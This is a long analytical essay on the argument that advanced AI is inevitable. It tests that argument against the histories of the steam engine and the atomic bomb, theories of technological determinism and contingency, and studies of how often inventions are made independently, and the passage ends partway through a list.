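# The atomic bomb and the steam engine as analogies for AI, and the argument that some inventions are inevitable

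## The argument and the two inventions behind it

The inevitability argument is the claim that someone will build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) whatever any person, company or government decides. Advanced AI here means systems that match or outdo people at nearly all intellectual work; writers call systems far beyond human ability superintelligence. People who make the argument often cite the steam engine as a technology that many people were approaching at once, so that losing any one inventor would have mattered little. They also point to the atomic bomb, whose makers foresaw its danger and built it anyway.

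AI developers have made the claim in public for several years. In a May 2023 blog post, three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult because its benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more groups are trying, and it is part of the path technology is already following. Stopping it, they wrote, would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Cuthbertson (2023) reported the post under the headline *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*, which is a stronger claim than the post made.

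Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, went further in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he judged that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He reasoned that if one company holds back, others will get there nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would carry on and nobody could make them stop. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must limit how fast they improve their models so that work on safety can keep up. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November, still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work,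 make the argument most bluntly. In *The future of AI is already written*, they claim that the only choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

Some people inside and outside the industry reject this. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, complained in a statement of "lazy" thinking that treats superintelligence as inevitable and leaves only the question of how to make it safe. Wang also wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", so he seems to object more to the path the companies are on than to the forecast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei, makes the broader claim that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop where the money is and regulation changes where the money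 is. Karpf states this in a few lines and does not test it on past cases.

### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first commercially successful piston steam engine in 1712. Mine owners used it to pump water out of their mines. The engine is driven mostly by the pressure of the outside air, not the steam. A piston sits in an upright cylinder and hangs by a chain from one end of a rocking beam; the pump rods hang from the other end. A boiler feeds steam into the cylinder at roughly atmospheric pressure while the weight of the pump rods pulls the piston up. When the cylinder is full, a valve shuts off the steam and a jet of cold water sprays in. The steam condenses into water, which takes up less than a thousandth of the space, leaving a partial vacuum under the piston. The air above then pushes the piston down, which tips the beam and lifts the pump rods and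 the water.

The force of the stroke equals the area of the piston multiplied by the difference in pressure above and below it. One engine from about 1725 survives in Dartmouth, in south-west England, with a cylinder 56 centimetres across. A perfect vacuum in that cylinder would give a force equal to the weight of about two and a half tonnes, but a real engine had only a partial vacuum and produced less force. The design wasted a lot of coal because the cold spray chilled the cylinder, and each new charge of steam had to reheat it. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot, which roughly doubled the work an engine did per unit of fuel.

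- 1690: Denis Papin, a French physicist working in Germany, describes a small cylinder in which condensing steam lets air pressure push a piston down.
- 1698: Thomas Savery patents a steam pump in England. It has no piston.
- 1712: Newcomen's first successful engine starts work near Dudley Castle, in the English Midlands.
- 1733: About a hundred Newcomen engines are at work.
- 1765: Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, thinks of the separate condenser.
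- 1769: Watt patents it.

Historians disagree about how much Newcomen knew of Papin's and Savery's work, and the answer matters for how independent these efforts were.

### The atomic bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If, on average, more than one of these splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially in a chain reaction. A single fission releases a tiny amount of energy, and in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes that a useful weapon has to scale this up by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Eighty doublings turn one fission into about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium, and with fast neutrons they take less than a millionth of a second. The reaction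 dies out if too many neutrons escape through the surface of the material, so the designers need a critical mass, an amount large and dense enough to sustain the reaction. They have to bring it together before stray neutrons start the reaction early and the energy released blows the pieces apart.

An atomic bomb can be made from uranium-235, which is hard to obtain, or plutonium, which is hard to detonate. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes an enormous industrial effort. The uranium bomb itself is fairly simple. It uses a gun design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. Plutonium is easier to obtain, because a nuclear reactor makes it out of the common form of uranium and chemists can then extract it. But reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity that starts the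 chain reaction too soon for the gun design to work. The bomb's designers instead had to surround a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives that squeeze it inwards from all sides at once, a technique called implosion. Ord recounts that the United States pursued both routes at the same time and finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of each other.

- 1933: Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in Britain, conceives of a neutron chain reaction and keeps the idea secret. Lev Landau has the same idea in the Soviet Union a year later.
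- December 1938: Otto Hahn discovers fission in Germany. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch work out the basic theory within weeks.
- January 1939: The discovery becomes public. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each see that a chain reaction may be possible, all within about a week.
- April 1939: Joliot-Curie's team publishes measurements showing that fission releases enough neutrons. Germany starts a secret project a week later.
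- August 1939: Szilard and Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about the bomb. A small American committee follows in October.
- 1941: American scientists isolate plutonium. British scientists report that a uranium-235 bomb is feasible.
- September 1942: General Leslie Groves takes charge of the American programme, the Manhattan Project, which now has top priority.
- July 1945: The United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico.
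- August 1945: The United States drops a uranium-235 bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

By Ord's count, all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb, and the American programme took six and a half years from the discovery of fission. It spent $1.83 billion, about 0.75% of one year's national output, and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. To build his steam engine, Newcomen needed only a workshop and a mine owner willing to pay. The "others" who would have made the invention are therefore craftsmen and their backers in the case of steam, but a handful of governments in the case of the bomb. It is disputed whether any of those governments would have finished without the particular people and war involved.

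### One of the two is a general-purpose technology

Economists have a name for inventions that change a whole economy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that appeared as a journal article in 1995, introduced the general-purpose technology, which has three characteristics:

- It spreads to most sectors of the economy.
- It keeps improving, so that its users' costs keep falling.
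- It makes it easier to invent new products and processes in the fields that use it.

Steam power meets all of these criteria, though it did so slowly. For decades it was used for little besides draining mines, and water remained the more important source of power in Britain until after the Industrial Revolution. Steam eventually drove mills, locomotives and ships. Each generation of engines burned less coal for the same work, and owners could build factories where there was no river. The bomb meets the criterion of improvement, since later weapons were far more powerful than those of 1945. It doesn't meet the criterion of spread, because only states acquire it and its only use is to destroy or threaten destruction. Nuclear power stations came out of the same physics, but they are an application of fission rather than of the bomb.

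The steam engine and the atomic bomb spread for different reasons. Thousands of separate buyers adopted steam engines because they were profitable, and none had to fear being ruined by a neighbour who bought one first. Governments wanted the bomb largely because an enemy might get it. Amodei attributes both motives to AI when he writes about its economic and military value together. If he is right, someone arguing that AI is inevitable can compare it to either invention, but has to say which feature of AI each comparison is about.

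### The argument in numbered steps

Nobody quoted above sets out the full argument, so the version below combines its usual parts. Prerequisites are the knowledge, materials, tools, money and demand that an invention needs to work. A decisive advantage is an economic or military gain so large that those who go without the technology cannot compete with those who adopt it.

- P1: Once the prerequisites of an invention exist, several parties can make it, so no one party's abstention prevents it.
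- P2: The histories of the steam engine and the atomic bomb bear this out.
- P3: Where an invention gives a decisive advantage, rivals cannot afford to forgo it.
- P4: Advanced AI is such an invention.
- C1: Someone will therefore build advanced AI, whatever any person, firm or state chooses.
- C2: Whoever builds it is therefore not to blame for doing so.

P1 is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a given person or group did not. P1 alone does not establish C1, because even if any one company could drop out without changing the result, all of them could still drop out together, or governments could force them to. The argument therefore also needs P3. Each party fears that another will defect and win, so a joint decision to abstain would not hold. Amodei's reasoning has this structure. His remark that other companies would build AI nearly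 as fast is P1, and his remark that authoritarian states would keep going is P3 applied to governments.

P1 and P3 also differ in scope. P1 covers every invention whose prerequisites are in place, while P3 covers only those that confer a decisive advantage. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, accuses the essay of sliding from the broad claim to the narrow one when it discusses technologies that people have held back. Narrowing the claim is legitimate, but the many inventions that several people made at about the same time then provide little support, because most of them gave nobody a decisive advantage. The evidence for P3 has to come from the few cases like the bomb.

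People rarely state C2 explicitly. Drago finds it implied, and his title is a term he coined for the belief that technology is preordained and its builders are therefore blameless. C2 does not follow from C1 without a further moral premise, that people bear no blame for a harm that would have happened without them. Many who accept C1 would reject that premise. Amodei comes close to this position. He thinks that nobody can stop AI, but also that the size of its risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. On that view, builders are still responsible for how they build it.

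### What an argument from historical analogy needs

P2 supports P1 by analogy, and any argument from the bomb to P3 is also an analogy. To argue this way is to infer that because the present case shares certain features with a past one, it will also share its outcome. The inference is only as strong as the link between the features and the outcome. AI and the bomb are both dangerous and both the work of brilliant scientists, but these similarities matter only if they are why the bomb was built. If fear of a German bomb in the middle of a world war moved governments to pay for the bomb, then the relevant similarity would be an equally strong fear in the case of AI.

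Ord studied the bomb for lessons about later technologies, including AI, but he warns that even a close repeat of the circumstances might end differently, since chance plays a large part. He recommends reading the bomb's history as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land". In 2022 he saw three differences from the 1940s: there was no total war, the technologies were not themselves weapons, and companies rather than national programmes were developing them. He hoped these differences would spare the world a similar arms race. That hope looks weaker now that the head of a leading AI company gives rivalry between states as a main reason for not stopping AI development.

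The cases must also be chosen independently of whether they fit the argument. Everyone has heard of the steam engine and the atomic bomb because people built them. Looking only at inventions that exist cannot show how often people could have built something and did not, so a fair test has to include feasible technologies that nobody developed.

Such a test also needs a way to tell which inventions offered a decisive advantage without looking at what became of them. Drago objects that Mechanize's position lacks one, because whenever people forgo a technology, the position's defenders can reply that its advantage was not decisive. P3 would then be true by definition, and no historical evidence could support or undermine it. To make P3 testable, its defenders have to judge the size of the advantage from what people knew before anyone decided whether to build the technology.

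## What it means to call an invention inevitable

People who call an invention inevitable may mean any of five things:

1. Someone would have made it eventually.
2. Someone would have made it at about the time it appeared.
3. It would have had the form it had.
4. People would have used it widely.
5. No choice could have prevented it.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Bi Sheng made movable type in China in the 1040s, and Johannes Gutenberg made it in Germany around 1450, probably without knowing of the Chinese work. If they invented it independently, someone was likely to invent it eventually, but the four centuries between them suggest that the timing was not inevitable.

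The aeroplane was likely to be invented around the 1900s, but its design was not settled. Several teams were attempting powered flight in that decade, and Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906, three years after the Wright brothers flew in North Carolina. Without the Wrights, someone else would probably have flown within a few years. The Wrights' machine had its elevator in front of the wings and banked by twisting them, but later designers dropped both features.

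The video telephone had a predictable form, since it is hard to see how one could work without a camera and a screen at each end of the line. The German post office opened a service of this kind in 1936, and the American company AT&T launched another in 1970, but few people used either.

Leaded petrol spread around the world because lead was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. American officials considered a ban in the 1920s and decided against it. Governments later banned it for cars in one country after another, ending with Algeria in 2021, so its wide use had always been within their control.

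C1, the conclusion that someone will build advanced AI whatever anyone chooses, is an instance of the fifth claim. That claim has a weak version, that no single party could prevent the invention, and a strong version, that all the parties acting together could not prevent it. Evidence that many people were close to an invention supports the first two claims and the weak version of the fifth, but not the strong version.

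### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) put forward a careful version of the first claim, which he named the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

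The condition is that research in general does not effectively stop, so a ban on one line of work would not breach it. Bostrom reasons that a neglected capability will arrive anyway, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding eventually make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Funding one field over another changes the order in which capabilities arrive but, on this view, not which ones eventually arrive. If research effectively stopped everywhere, because civilisation collapsed or a world government ended it, the conjecture would not apply. Bostrom notes that someone could accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop.

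The conjecture is also narrower than people sometimes make it. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an encyclopedia-style entry, gives it as the hypothesis that humanity will obtain all the technological capabilities that physics allows. This omits Bostrom's words "important basic", so a single useless device that nobody built would refute it. Bostrom's version is about capabilities, such as flight, and leaves open which machine provides them. He adds that people who obtain a capability might never use it. He also allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution could come at a very different time and place, or a slow trickle of inventions could replace it.

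So Bostrom defends the first of the five claims and leaves the other four open. He also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continued elsewhere. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second, and Bostrom gives a reason to think it unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

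### Contingency as sensitivity to small changes

An event is contingent if it depends on particular events or choices that could easily have gone otherwise. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, in *Historical contingency* (1997), treats this as a matter of degree, with an outcome being more contingent and less necessary the more sensitive it is to its initial conditions. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, but one dropped on a ridge may roll down either side, depending on a tiny difference in where it lands. Ben-Menahem's later chapter *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009) describes necessity and contingency as degrees of stability.

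On this account, an event can have causes without being necessary, and people's actions can make a difference whether or not they have free will. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* records that other writers use "contingency" to mean chance, unpredictability or free choice. Using the word in those senses would turn an argument about steam engines into one about whether the universe contains real chance.

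The historian Jeroen Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, puts the same idea in terms of possible paths through history. An outcome is inevitable if all or most of the paths that were open at some earlier date converge on it, and contingent if they diverge. An outcome can be contingent in this sense even if determinism, the view that each state of the world allows only one later state, is true, because two starting points that no historian could tell apart might still lead to very different outcomes. Bouterse's example is Archduke Franz Ferdinand, whose assassination in 1914 set off the First World War. Someone can believe that earlier causes determined the killing and also that slightly different events that morning would have saved the archduke and perhaps prevented the war.

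Deciding which paths were "open" requires a rule that excludes fantasies. Bouterse counts an alternative as historically possible if nothing in the historian's description of the time rules it out. Julius Caesar wearing a wristwatch is physically possible but fails this test because it contradicts what historians know about ancient Rome. For inventions, a fair counterfactual therefore keeps the prerequisites of the time and changes something smaller, such as whether one inventor lived or one committee approved the money.

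Bouterse points out that the answer also depends on what counts as a significantly different outcome. The paths from 1700 may all lead to some heat engine, but only a few to Newcomen's engine in 1712. Two historians who seem to disagree about inevitability may just be describing the outcome at different levels of detail.

Whether an invention was inevitable also depends on the starting date. Events rule out alternatives, so an outcome can be contingent in one decade and nearly certain in a later one. Amodei, for example, says powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor.

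### How much difference one team makes

Suppose n teams work independently on an invention, each with a 5% yearly rate of success, meaning that a team's chance of succeeding in any short period is 0.05 times the length of the period in years. The teams' rates add up, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(0.05n) years, and the chance of at least one success within T years is 1 − e^(−0.05nT).

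| Teams at the start | Expected wait | Expected wait with one team fewer | Chance of success within ten years | Same chance with one team fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 years | 4 years | 95% | 92% |
| 3 | 6.7 years | 10 years | 78% | 63% |
| 2 | 10 years | 20 years | 63% | 39% |
| 1 | 20 years | never | 39% | 0% |

Removing one of six teams delays the invention by eight months, while removing one of two delays it by ten years. With n teams, removing one causes a delay of 1/(0.05n(n − 1)) years, so the delay shrinks roughly with the square of the number of teams. The claim that "someone else would have done it" can therefore be nearly true when many teams are working on an invention, but badly misleading when only two are.

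As long as one team keeps working at a constant rate, the chance of success approaches 100% over time. The first of the five claims therefore follows almost directly from the model's assumption that nobody gives up. If each team also has a 5% yearly rate of quitting for good, it has an even chance of succeeding before it quits. The chance that nobody ever succeeds is then 1 in 64 with six teams, 1 in 4 with two and 1 in 2 with one. Bostrom's condition rules out this outcome by assuming that research continues.

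Real teams also watch each other. Suppose that news of the first success shows the other teams that the invention is possible, and their success rate rises from 5% to 50% a year. The expected date of the first success stays the same, because until then the teams have no success to learn from, but the invention spreads much faster afterwards. Six teams would take 49 years on average to all succeed if they worked independently, but only about eight if they learned from the first success.

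With two teams, the second now follows the first after two years on average, but without the first team's demonstration it would have needed another 20 years on average. The two-year gap therefore understates how far the first team brought the invention forward. A short gap is good evidence of replaceability only if the second team did not know that the first had succeeded and had not borrowed from its earlier work.

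Teams can depend on each other in other ways. If six teams are all waiting for the same missing discovery, they are no faster than one team until it arrives, and removing one of them hardly matters. If two governments are each working on a weapon only because they believe the other is, removing one may stop both. The combined rate then falls from 10% a year to zero, whereas the model that treats teams as independent would put it at 5%.

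### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. A person can hold either of these claims without the other. The economist Heilbroner (1967) defended a moderate version of both in *Do Machines Make History?*, starting from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist.

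Heilbroner argued that technology advances in a fixed sequence, along "one and only one grand avenue of advance". No society could reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He gave three pieces of evidence:

- Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a shared frontier of knowledge.
- Technology rarely leaps ahead. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700.
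- Scientists can say roughly what technology will be capable of 25 or even 50 years ahead, though they cannot give a timetable.

He thought these showed only that the idea was plausible, and the second and third are weak. He conceded that advances look gradual "particularly in retrospect", which could reflect hindsight bias, and he cited another book's list of mistaken predictions.

His explanation of why there should be a sequence is stronger. Inventors are limited to the knowledge of their time and to what its industries can make. A steam engine requires some understanding of steam and also iron cylinders cast accurately enough for a piston to fit, which Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to get. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in antiquity, but it was a toy, and no metalworking industry of the time could have turned it into a source of power. In Heilbroner's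 view, Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator in the nineteenth century also came too early. Many industries have to change together before one new machine is useful, and that takes specialised firms and slowly accumulated capital.

This explains why an invention cannot arrive before its prerequisites, but it does not show that the invention must arrive once they are in place, as P1 requires. Heilbroner limited his sequence to societies that want to develop such technology, and he acknowledged that some have not. One of his footnotes also supports the case against inevitability on the third of the five claims. It quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explode. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that invention is orderly, but they also show how many forms one capability can take.

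Heilbroner was more cautious about how technology affects society. A steam-powered factory changes how people work because it needs workers who arrive and leave on a strict schedule and managers to coordinate them. It does not determine who owns the factory, since the Soviet Union and the United States ran similar machines under different systems of ownership. He called this position "soft determinism," a phrase he borrowed from William James.

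Heilbroner's sequence comes from limits on what people can make. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a different mechanism, military and economic competition. In his account, societies try out many technologies and ways of organising themselves. Some of these make a society richer or stronger in war, and the societies that adopt them conquer their neighbours, outgrow them or are imitated. Eventually the advantageous technologies are everywhere, even if most people would have preferred to live without them. Dafoe also sorted determinist claims by how autonomous technology is in each and how much it shapes society. He argued that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales, because competition among many societies over centuries can have a predictable result while each society's decisions remain open.

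This is the mechanism behind P3. But it selects among technologies that already exist, so it better explains why an invention spreads than why anyone first makes it. It can explain the first maker only if rivals foresee the advantage and are willing to pay for it in advance.

### The reply that social groups settle the form

Most scholars who study technology reject determinism. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker 2015), first published in 1984, is one of the founding texts of their approach. It starts from a rule in the sociology of science that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, the belief in X-rays needs a social explanation as much as the belief in N-rays, a form of radiation that turned out not to exist. Pinch and Bijker apply the same rule to machines. A historian who follows them can't explain a design's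 success just by saying it was the best, and has to ask who thought it was best and what they wanted it for.

*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* summarises the three stages of Pinch and Bijker's method. The researcher first shows that different people understood the object differently, then finds out how one version won and the others disappeared, and finally connects this to the wider society. Their example is the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century, many designs had an equal claim to the name. According to UMSL's teaching notes, *The Social Construction*, the people who influenced the design included engineers, riders and opponents of cycling, and many of them thought it improper for women to ride a high-wheeler. Several models had some success besides the high-wheeled penny-farthing, which people now tend to see as the modern bicycle's direct ancestor. Lawson's bicyclette,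 which was closer to the modern machine, failed in its own day but led to the safety bicycle.

This is good evidence against the third claim, that an invention had to take the form it took. It is weak evidence against the first, because all the rival designs were bicycles, and it seems some pedal-driven machine would have arrived whichever group got its way. A determinist could add that nearly everyone ended up riding the safety bicycle anyway. A critic would need to answer with a case in which the groups settled on a different design and kept it.

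Some of the approach's followers think it pays too little attention to power. *The Social Construction of Technology* keeps the idea that design is an open process with several possible outcomes, but adds concepts from organisational sociology and political economy to account for the structures that influence it. If a few rich firms or governments dominate the process, the design may be open in principle but hard for anyone else to change.

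### Determinism and fatalism

Fatalism is the view that something will happen whatever anyone chooses. Determinism is the view that causes fix the outcome, and those causes include people's choices. Even if determinism is true, a weapon that exists partly because a government funded it might not have been built if the government had decided otherwise. C1 is fatalist because it says the outcome does not depend on what any person, firm or state chooses. Neither determinism about the universe nor Heilbroner's fixed sequence is enough to support it.

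In practice people mix the two views. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) objects that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI treats it as an outside force, although scholars think society shapes technology. Its main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who warned in an October 2025 video that AI could destroy about 100 million American jobs in ten years. But Sanders also proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care. He takes the technology's arrival for granted but thinks its effects are open to choice.

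In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Keller identifies as a technodeterminist but rejects the essay's conclusion. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers delay the water but never stop it. Keller answers that much of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The route can matter as well as the end point. In Keller's view, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands died and millions had to leave their homes. So even someone who accepts the first of the five claims about AI has reasons to care when AI arrives and who controls it.

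Dotson (2015) notes that critics have long called technological determinism antidemocratic. If the course of technology is already fixed, voters have nothing to decide. This is a reason to worry about the effects of believing in determinism, but it has no bearing on whether determinism is true.

### Whether a claim without a date can be refuted

A claim that an invention is inevitable can never be disproved if it gives no date. If the invention arrives, it confirms the claim, and until then a defender can always say that it hasn't arrived yet. The same objection applies to Bostrom's conjecture. He is right that it isn't a tautology, since he can describe a world in which it is false. But nobody in that world could ever observe that it was false, because they would have to wait forever to see that a capability never came.

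The model of competing teams shows that a date, or at least a rate, would make the claim of inevitability testable. If six teams each succeed at a rate of 5% a year, the probability of thirty years without a success is about 1 in 8,000, and a reasonable observer who saw this happen would reject the assumptions. But if no rate was given in advance, the defender can say that it was 0.5% all along. Thirty years of failure then has a probability of 41%, which gives little reason to doubt that someone will succeed eventually.

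A defender of inevitability could reply that general claims about history rest on many cases and need not be refutable by any single case. This is a fair reply if each case has a date by which the invention should have appeared. Researchers could list the capabilities that experts thought feasible and valuable at some past date, and count how many existed 30 or 50 years later. A low count would be evidence against the general claim, as long as its defenders had said in advance what they expected. Nobody can re-run history to show that an invention was contingent, so people who say it was also have to be specific, by naming the small change that would have mattered and tracing its likely effects.

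Without a date, the claim also can't show that trying to delay the technology is pointless, because "someone will build it eventually" is consistent with a delay of five years or two centuries. An argument that a pause in AI development would be futile needs the second or fifth claim, plus an estimate of how soon others would build the technology.

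## Simultaneous invention as evidence

Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray submitted his own filing. If Bell had fallen ill that winter, Americans would probably still have had a telephone, credited to Gray. Coincidences like this are the main evidence for P1, the premise that several parties can make an invention once its prerequisites exist.

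The telephone is a multiple, an invention or discovery that two or more people or teams make independently. An invention or discovery that only one person or team makes is a singleton. Under the definition in *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999), multiples are often simultaneous but need not be.

An article in The Psychologist illustrates the usual inference with the electric lamp, which Thomas Edison patented in the United States and Joseph Swan in Britain. The two men worked separately and had different lives and talents, but they shared the scientific knowledge, materials and demand for lighting of the late 1870s. A sociologist can therefore argue that these conditions produced the lamp and that it "would have emerged anyway".

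If Swan really worked independently, his lamp would have existed without Edison. It doesn't follow that someone else would have invented the lamp without either man, so the existence of two inventors alone doesn't show that it was inevitable. Any conclusion about inventions in general also depends on whether the lamp is typical.

### The lists

The best-known attempt to show that simultaneous invention is typical is *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922), in which two American sociologists listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it does not depend on any single inventor. The list includes the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, the discovery of oxygen by Scheele and Priestley, and several rival claimants to the steamboat. About 90 of the entries name two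 people or teams, about 35 name three, and 13 name five or more.

The sociologist Robert Merton took up the subject in 1961 with a longer list, of 261 cases by the writer Brian Potter's count. He also made the bolder claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation, such as news of the first discovery causing everyone else to stop looking. Merton's evidence included the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Later scientists, who could not have known of them, made the same discoveries again.

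Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that the idea of multiple discovery had itself been discovered many times. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein were among the many people who had noticed that discoveries tend to come in pairs and had drawn similar conclusions. The patent scholar Mark Lemley makes the most sweeping modern version of the claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that nearly all were invented by more than one person or team at about the same time, and that the exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

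A list of multiples, however long, cannot show how common multiples are, because it leaves out discoveries made by only one person or group. Ogburn and Thomas collected their 148 cases from histories of science and didn't count how many of those other discoveries the histories contained. The 148 cases would be 15% of a thousand discoveries but 0.15% of a hundred thousand.

### Whether the rivals made the same thing

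The number of multiples also depends on how alike two inventions must be to count as one. Ogburn and Thomas acknowledged that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino and Harvey had contributed such different amounts. But they kept the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, even though Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail than Kant had 41 years earlier.

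Some of their entries are hard to defend as simultaneous inventions. They credit the basic principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived more than eighteen centuries apart. They list Samuel Langley with the Wrights for the flying machine, although Langley's piloted aircraft crashed into a river in 1903. For the incandescent lamp, they give two names from the 1830s and 1840s and omit both Edison and Swan. A case like hydrostatics may still support the claim that someone would have made the discovery eventually, but it isn't evidence that the discovery would have come at a particular time.

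A general description of an invention will nearly always produce more multiples than a precise one. Carl Gustaf de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882 and Charles Parsons built one in 1884. They are a multiple if the invention is "a steam turbine", but the machines were of different types, so neither man invented the other's. Multiples are therefore better evidence that someone would have met the need in some way than that the invention would have taken a particular form.

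### Whether they worked alone

Two inventors can also look independent when one has learned from the other. Charles Goodyear in the United States and Thomas Hancock in Britain both found ways to vulcanise rubber, a treatment that makes it durable. But Hancock seems to have started only after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Without Goodyear, Hancock might not have found his process. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, gives this example and a less certain one. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication describing a Russian inventor's electric tram, but nobody knows whether he took the idea from it.

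People who reach the same idea independently may still have relied on the same earlier work. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2009) notes that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's book on population. Wallace could have supplied the theory without Darwin, but this doesn't show whether anyone else could have supplied Malthus's argument. Counting the two naturalists as separate evidence that the theory was inevitable therefore overstates the case, unless others at the time were also close to making Malthus's argument.

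Counts of multiples can also be too low. Kelly points out that Darwin might easily have died on his voyage before publishing anything. The world would then celebrate Wallace alone, and natural selection would look like a singleton even though two people had been capable of discovering it. Counts of finished inventions also miss inventors who give up when they hear that a rival has succeeded. No list shows whether giving up lowers the number of multiples more than copying raises it.

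### Attempts at a rate

To estimate a rate, researchers have to begin with a set of discoveries that they chose without regard to how many people made each one. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts:

- Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through on average, and doubles this to about 2.5% per project.
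- Hill and Stein studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, usually in confidence, before publishing. From 1999 to 2017, separate teams were working on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9% of cases.
- Painter and colleagues looked for technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine. More than one paper introduced the same term in the same year in 197 of 3,488 cases, or 5.6%. Clancy thinks this is too high, since one author may have written several of the papers.
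- Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected 1,329 decisions in which the US patent office considered which of two applicants had been first to invent something. By Clancy's reckoning, that is about 0.02% of the successful applications from those years.

Clancy settles on 2–3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries. He also makes a rough estimate for inventions over a longer period. Patent examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of American patents as grounds for rejecting someone's later application within about ten years. At most 57% of such rejections seem to have ended the application, so at most about 8% of patented inventions were reinvented over the decade. Clancy puts little weight on this number because it leaves out any inventors who found the patent in a search and dropped the idea, and it may include applicants who were copying.

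These rates do not support a general claim of inevitability. If a scientist abandons an idea and there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else will publish it, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54–67%. Clancy concludes that for most papers and patents, nobody would reproduce the work within two decades if it were erased from history.

Potter's figures are far higher. He took the inventions of 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, about 190 in all, and looked for rivals to each. He counted three kinds:

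- Descriptions of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs made one, though the materials of his day would almost certainly not have allowed him to build it.
- Serious attempts on workable lines that failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch managed it.
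- Successes and near-successes, such as the jet engines that Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain developed separately in the 1930s.

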